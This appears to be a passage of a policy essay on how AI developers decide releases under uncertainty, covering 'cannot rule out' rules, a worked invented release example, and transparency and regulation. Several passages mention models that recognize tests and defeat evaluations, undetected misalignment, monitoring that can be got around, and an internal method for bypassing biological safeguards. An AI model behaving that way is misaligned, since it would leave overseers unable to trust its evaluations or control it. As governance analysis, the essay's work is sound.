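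The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about error. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Their judgement must include a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

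A safety margin can amount to a robust rule. Suppose a score of 70 on some test marks a dangerous capability, and the testers think better prompting could add up to 15 points. A developer that acts at 55 guards against the largest error it finds credible. Anthropic's first policy had such a margin, a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company removed it in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size. That is a fair reason to distrust the sixfold figure, but immature science is usually a reason for a larger margin.

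| Framework | Main test | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability thresholds, then a strong argument and a comparison of risks and benefits | Two executives decide |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High and Critical capability thresholds | In several cases, OpenAI has assumed that the capability is present |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Safety documentation before a run continues | Any senior reviewer can stop the run |
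| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Alert thresholds, then a safety case | An early warning triggers a response plan |
| EU code | Tiers of risk that the company defines | The company applies a safety margin |

None of the five gives a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers have often dealt with inconclusive tests by asking whether they can rule a capability out. Let q be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Extra safeguards cost k, and going without them costs L if the capability is there. Assuming the safeguards work, they are worth having when

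q × L > k, or q > k/L

If the tests leave a range of credible values, from q₁ up to q₂, a developer that waits for proof adds safeguards only if q₁ is above k/L. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule the capability out does so if q₂ is above k/L. The second rule is maxmin expected utility, because the lowest expected value of going without safeguards is −q₂ × L.

For example, suppose that adding the safeguards loses 10 units of value and missing a danger loses 1,000, so that the cut-off for q is 1 per cent. If q could be anything from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the developer can't rule the capability out and adds the safeguards. A developer that instead averaged the two figures, giving the higher one a weight of 2 per cent, would get about 0.5 per cent and leave the safeguards out. The "cannot rule out" rule is therefore already ambiguity-averse, since it puts no weights on the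 competing estimates.

No test can bring q₂ down to zero, so anyone who uses the rule must have some cut-off in mind, and companies don't publish theirs. A single cautious decision also doesn't show which rule a company follows. In the example, the average with equal weights is about 10 per cent, so a company using an ordinary expected-value calculation would also choose the safeguards.

Anthropic set the best-known precedent in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. It did so because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

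OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December 2025, the company was planning as though each new model might pose a High risk, according to a brief news item about its cybersecurity work (Coulton, 2025).

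In both 2025 cases, the company responded to doubt by strengthening its safeguards and still released the product. This was a smaller sacrifice than holding the model back, which probably made caution easier to accept. But the companies applied the cautious test only to what the models could do, and not to whether the safeguards would work, a separate question that also had a range of credible answers.

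In the numerical example, suppose the safeguards might stop anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent of the harm. With q at 20 per cent, the remaining expected loss is between 2 and 100 units. If the release is worth 60 units, the developer should go ahead under the most optimistic assumption about its safeguards but not under the most pessimistic one. A developer that assumes the worst about capability but uses its best guess about safeguards is being cautious about only one of the two.

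### Astra and Mythos 5.2

OpenAI faced a more expensive version of this choice in August 2026. After testing its unreleased model Astra for a few days, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

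Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave some idea of the delays and extra computing involved. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI was responding partly to Astra and partly to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra played no part in that incident.

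Stronger evidence came on December 1, when the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. If OpenAI had waited for such outside confirmation, it would have gone almost four months without the extra precautions.

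In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology. That threshold concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts (perhaps a few hundred people) whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

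Saying that a model "has not crossed" a threshold could mean that the company's best estimate is below the threshold, or that every credible estimate is. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has crossed at between 1 and 30 per cent, with a best estimate of 5 per cent. The first standard would let the company treat the model as below the threshold, but the second might not. Anthropic's current policy doesn't set one of these standards for all its thresholds, and the company says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed.

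The same model, Mythos 5.2, shows why the standard matters. In the system card published with its release, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In 2025, an uncertain assessment of Opus 4 was enough to trigger stricter safeguards. One day after the date on the Mythos card, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. But an outsider would struggle to predict from these cases how Anthropic will treat the next uncertain result.

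The biology and cyber decisions don't directly show that one company is more careful than the other. Testers can watch a model break into a simulated network, but they can't let anyone build a weapon, so the evidence on biology is less direct. A developer that applied "cannot rule out" evenly would therefore probably trigger it more often in biology. A mistake about Mythos 5.2 might matter less than it seems, because Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached the lower biology threshold. For the higher threshold, it plans to extend similar protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on specific threats.

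### A procedure that others can follow

A developer could make its rule much clearer without adopting a complicated theory. It would need to publish six things for each major decision:

1. The options, including a delay of a stated length and what the developer would do with the time.
2. A reference model: the developer's best estimate of the probability of a defined catastrophe over a defined period, with the steps behind it.
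3. The set of other probabilities it takes seriously, and the reason each edge of the set lies where it does.
4. The decision rule, with any number that the rule needs.
5. The probability at which the choice would flip to another option.
6. The evidence that would shrink or widen the set, and the date of the next review.

A developer should choose its decision rule before it sees the test results. Otherwise, it can pick the rule that gives the answer it wants. Ziosi and colleagues note that in established risk management, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks. The developer should also settle its list of options early, particularly if it uses minimax regret.

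Delay belongs on the list because developers use it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A developer that has stated what would end a pause can defend it more easily and will find it harder to abandon under pressure.

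The third item takes the most work, and causal scenarios are probably the best starting point for it. None of the frameworks described above appears to require the fifth item, which takes little work to produce. It may be the most useful number to a reviewer, because people who can't agree on p may still agree about whether p could be above a particular value.

### The invented decision on one page

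Here is how the developer in the release example might fill in the six items. All the numbers are again invented.

**Options.** The developer can release the model fully (hosted, so that the developer can monitor it), release it in stages, delay three months for testing, or hold it. The delay takes 20 units off the value of a later full release. The testing has a 20 per cent chance of settling the dispute about p. If it does, the developer will release the model fully or hold it, depending on the answer; otherwise, the developer will hold it.

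In the reference model, the probability p of a catastrophe under full release is 0.0005. This is a 10 per cent chance that somebody makes a serious attempt to cause one, multiplied by a 0.5 per cent chance that monitoring misses it. Staging the release cuts p tenfold, as before.

The set contains values of p from 0.0001 to 0.02. Everyone accepts the 10 per cent figure. The top of the range comes from experts who think monitoring could miss 20 per cent of serious attempts, and the bottom from those who think it would miss 0.1 per cent.

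**Rule.** Ellsberg's, with equal weight on the value under the reference model and the lowest value over the set.

| Option | Value under reference model | Lowest value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 75 | −900 | −412.5 |
| Staged release | 57.5 | −40 | 8.75 |
| Three-month delay | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Holding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Flip points.** The developer chooses staged release. It would choose the delay if the top of the range were above about 0.021, and full release if the top were below about 0.0013. With the range unchanged, the developer would also choose the delay if the reference model's weight were below about 46 per cent.

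If monitoring catches all of 100 realistic simulated attacks, the top of the range falls to about 0.003. Catching about 235 without a miss would lower it enough for full release. If anyone finds a repeatable way around the monitoring, the top of the range rises to 0.03, and the developer withdraws the model and starts the delay. The developer will review the decision after three months in any case.

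The page shows that the decision is close. Staging wins by about three units, but it would lose if the pessimists thought monitoring missed 22 per cent of attempts instead of 20. A reviewer with a week should therefore examine the monitoring and the tenfold reduction from staging, rather than whether the reference model should be 0.0005 or 0.0004.

The choice of rule matters too. Minimax regret would also lead to staged release, but under maxmin, holding and the delay tie for first. A company that prefers Ellsberg's rule has to defend the 50 per cent weight, which no test can determine. But everyone can see the number and argue about it, whereas under most current frameworks an executive makes the equivalent judgement without stating it.

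### The temptation to narrow the set

A developer that writes its own set has a reason to make it narrow. In the example, full release is worth 40 units more than staged release before counting any catastrophe, and the developer gets that benefit if it persuades reviewers that monitoring almost never fails. It could do this without lying, by running many tests and stopping after a good batch, or by consulting experts who already trust its methods.

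A developer could also redefine the threat. According to Anthropic's change log, for example, on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from theft by the few employees who might manage it. This argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the new threat model was better or just more convenient.

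Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough that overall progress stays level. The company said it was trying to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. The threshold evidently remained reachable after these changes, since Anthropic declared four months later that it had been met.

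A few rules would reduce the temptation. The developer could apply changes that narrow the set only from the next AI model onwards, unless outsiders have checked the evidence for them. It could show the old edges next to the new ones, with the decision the old edges would have produced. The writer of OpenAI's dissent report could include their own range for p, and the final set could include that range if the writer supports it with checkable evidence. Outside reviewers could be allowed to add a probability model but not to remove one.

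That last rule would tilt the process towards caution, so reviewers should have to meet the same standard of evidence as the developer. They should also have to consider the dangers of holding, or the set will be one-sided.

### When commitments depend on rivals

Competitors give developers another reason to relax their requirements. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic makes two firm commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors. If it has a model that crosses the research threshold and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have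 such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Companies keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic will often lack clear evidence of what its rivals are doing. Neither commitment then applies, although the company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. Uncertainty about rivals therefore removes a duty to delay, whereas Anthropic became more cautious when it was unsure what Opus 4 could do.

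Anthropic's worry about rivals is legitimate, but a developer can include the danger from a careless competitor in its calculation without relaxing its standard. In the one-page example, this danger lowers the value of holding if staged release would reduce the danger. It can justify full release only if full release would reduce the danger more than staging would. Given the scores in the table, the extra reduction would have to be more than about 0.8 percentage points. A company that cites competition as a reason for full release should estimate this extra reduction and give a range.

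Comparisons with rivals can also hide the total risk. Suppose two companies have similar models, and each believes that most attackers could use the other's model instead. Each might estimate that its own release adds only 0.0005 to the probability of a catastrophe, while the two models together create a probability of 0.005. Both estimates may be right, but neither includes most of the risk. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring its reports to acknowledge significant absolute risks. If the comparison with rivals is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

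### Making claims that outsiders can check

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether a developer's claims are true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that today's claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra therefore considers talk of auditing premature until companies and outside investigators produce far more evidence.

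One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence. On their own, two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". These words could cover a wide range of probabilities. "Very unlikely" could mean one in 2,000, which is the reference model's value of p in the release example, or one in 50, which is the pessimists' value.

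The four lines are also harder to combine without numbers. Together they can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they would all fail for the same reason. A model that recognizes tests could defeat several of them at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, but a reader can't work out how much it affects the judgment of "very unlikely".

Some claims are already more precise. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for bypassing its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal in October, after comparing the method with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but an outsider with access to both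 sets of results could repeat the comparison.

Cotra's remedy is to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would let competitors copy methods that work, bring in people who don't profit from moving fast, and expose evaluators who are too friendly. But when METR, where Cotra works, investigated the Hugging Face incident, it described its methods without releasing its prompts or code. Full details of a weakness in biological safeguards would be even harder to publish, so reviewers would have to see some of the evidence in private.

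The six published items would answer only part of Cotra's complaint. A developer could fill in the page with precise numbers that have little behind them, and precision might give them unearned authority. But the page at least separates what a reviewer could check from what remains a matter of judgement:

| Published item | What a reviewer could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Options and rule | Whether the developer fixed them before testing and then followed them | Whether the rule is cautious enough |
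| Reference model and flip points | The arithmetic, and any step with test data behind it | Steps that nobody can test |
| Edges of the set | Whether the evidence exists and others can reproduce it | How much support a dissenting view needs |
| Evidence for changing the set | Whether the tests took place and the developer reported every result | Whether simulated attacks resemble real ones |

Reviewers need access early enough to influence the decision. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers see the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the company has acted. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before it acts. About once a year, it also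 commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether its decisions were good. This check would be more informative if the procedures included a named rule and a flip point.

OpenAI's training guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to verify a safety case. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies and have about the same access as employees. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators would be well placed to notice if a developer ran 20 batches of tests and reported only one.

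California's Senate Bill 53 offers a legal route. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach behind the bill, in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed developers' frameworks should be, and they want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

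The amount of detail required affects how easily the state can enforce the law. Senate Bill 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that "very unlikely" is false. It could much more easily investigate a statement that monitoring caught all of 100 simulated attacks, or that the developer would withdraw the model if someone found a repeatable way around the monitoring. The state could ask for the six items without telling companies which rule to use or how much risk to accept. That would suit a law meant to produce evidence for later policy, though companies would still have to answer the hardest question themselves.

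Over time, a regulator could also test whether a developer's ranges for the individual steps are reliable. Suppose that before each of 20 tests, a developer gives a range that it expects to contain the monitoring failure rate 95 per cent of the time. About 19 of the ranges should contain the result. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the regulator has reason to widen the next set before the developer uses it to justify a release.
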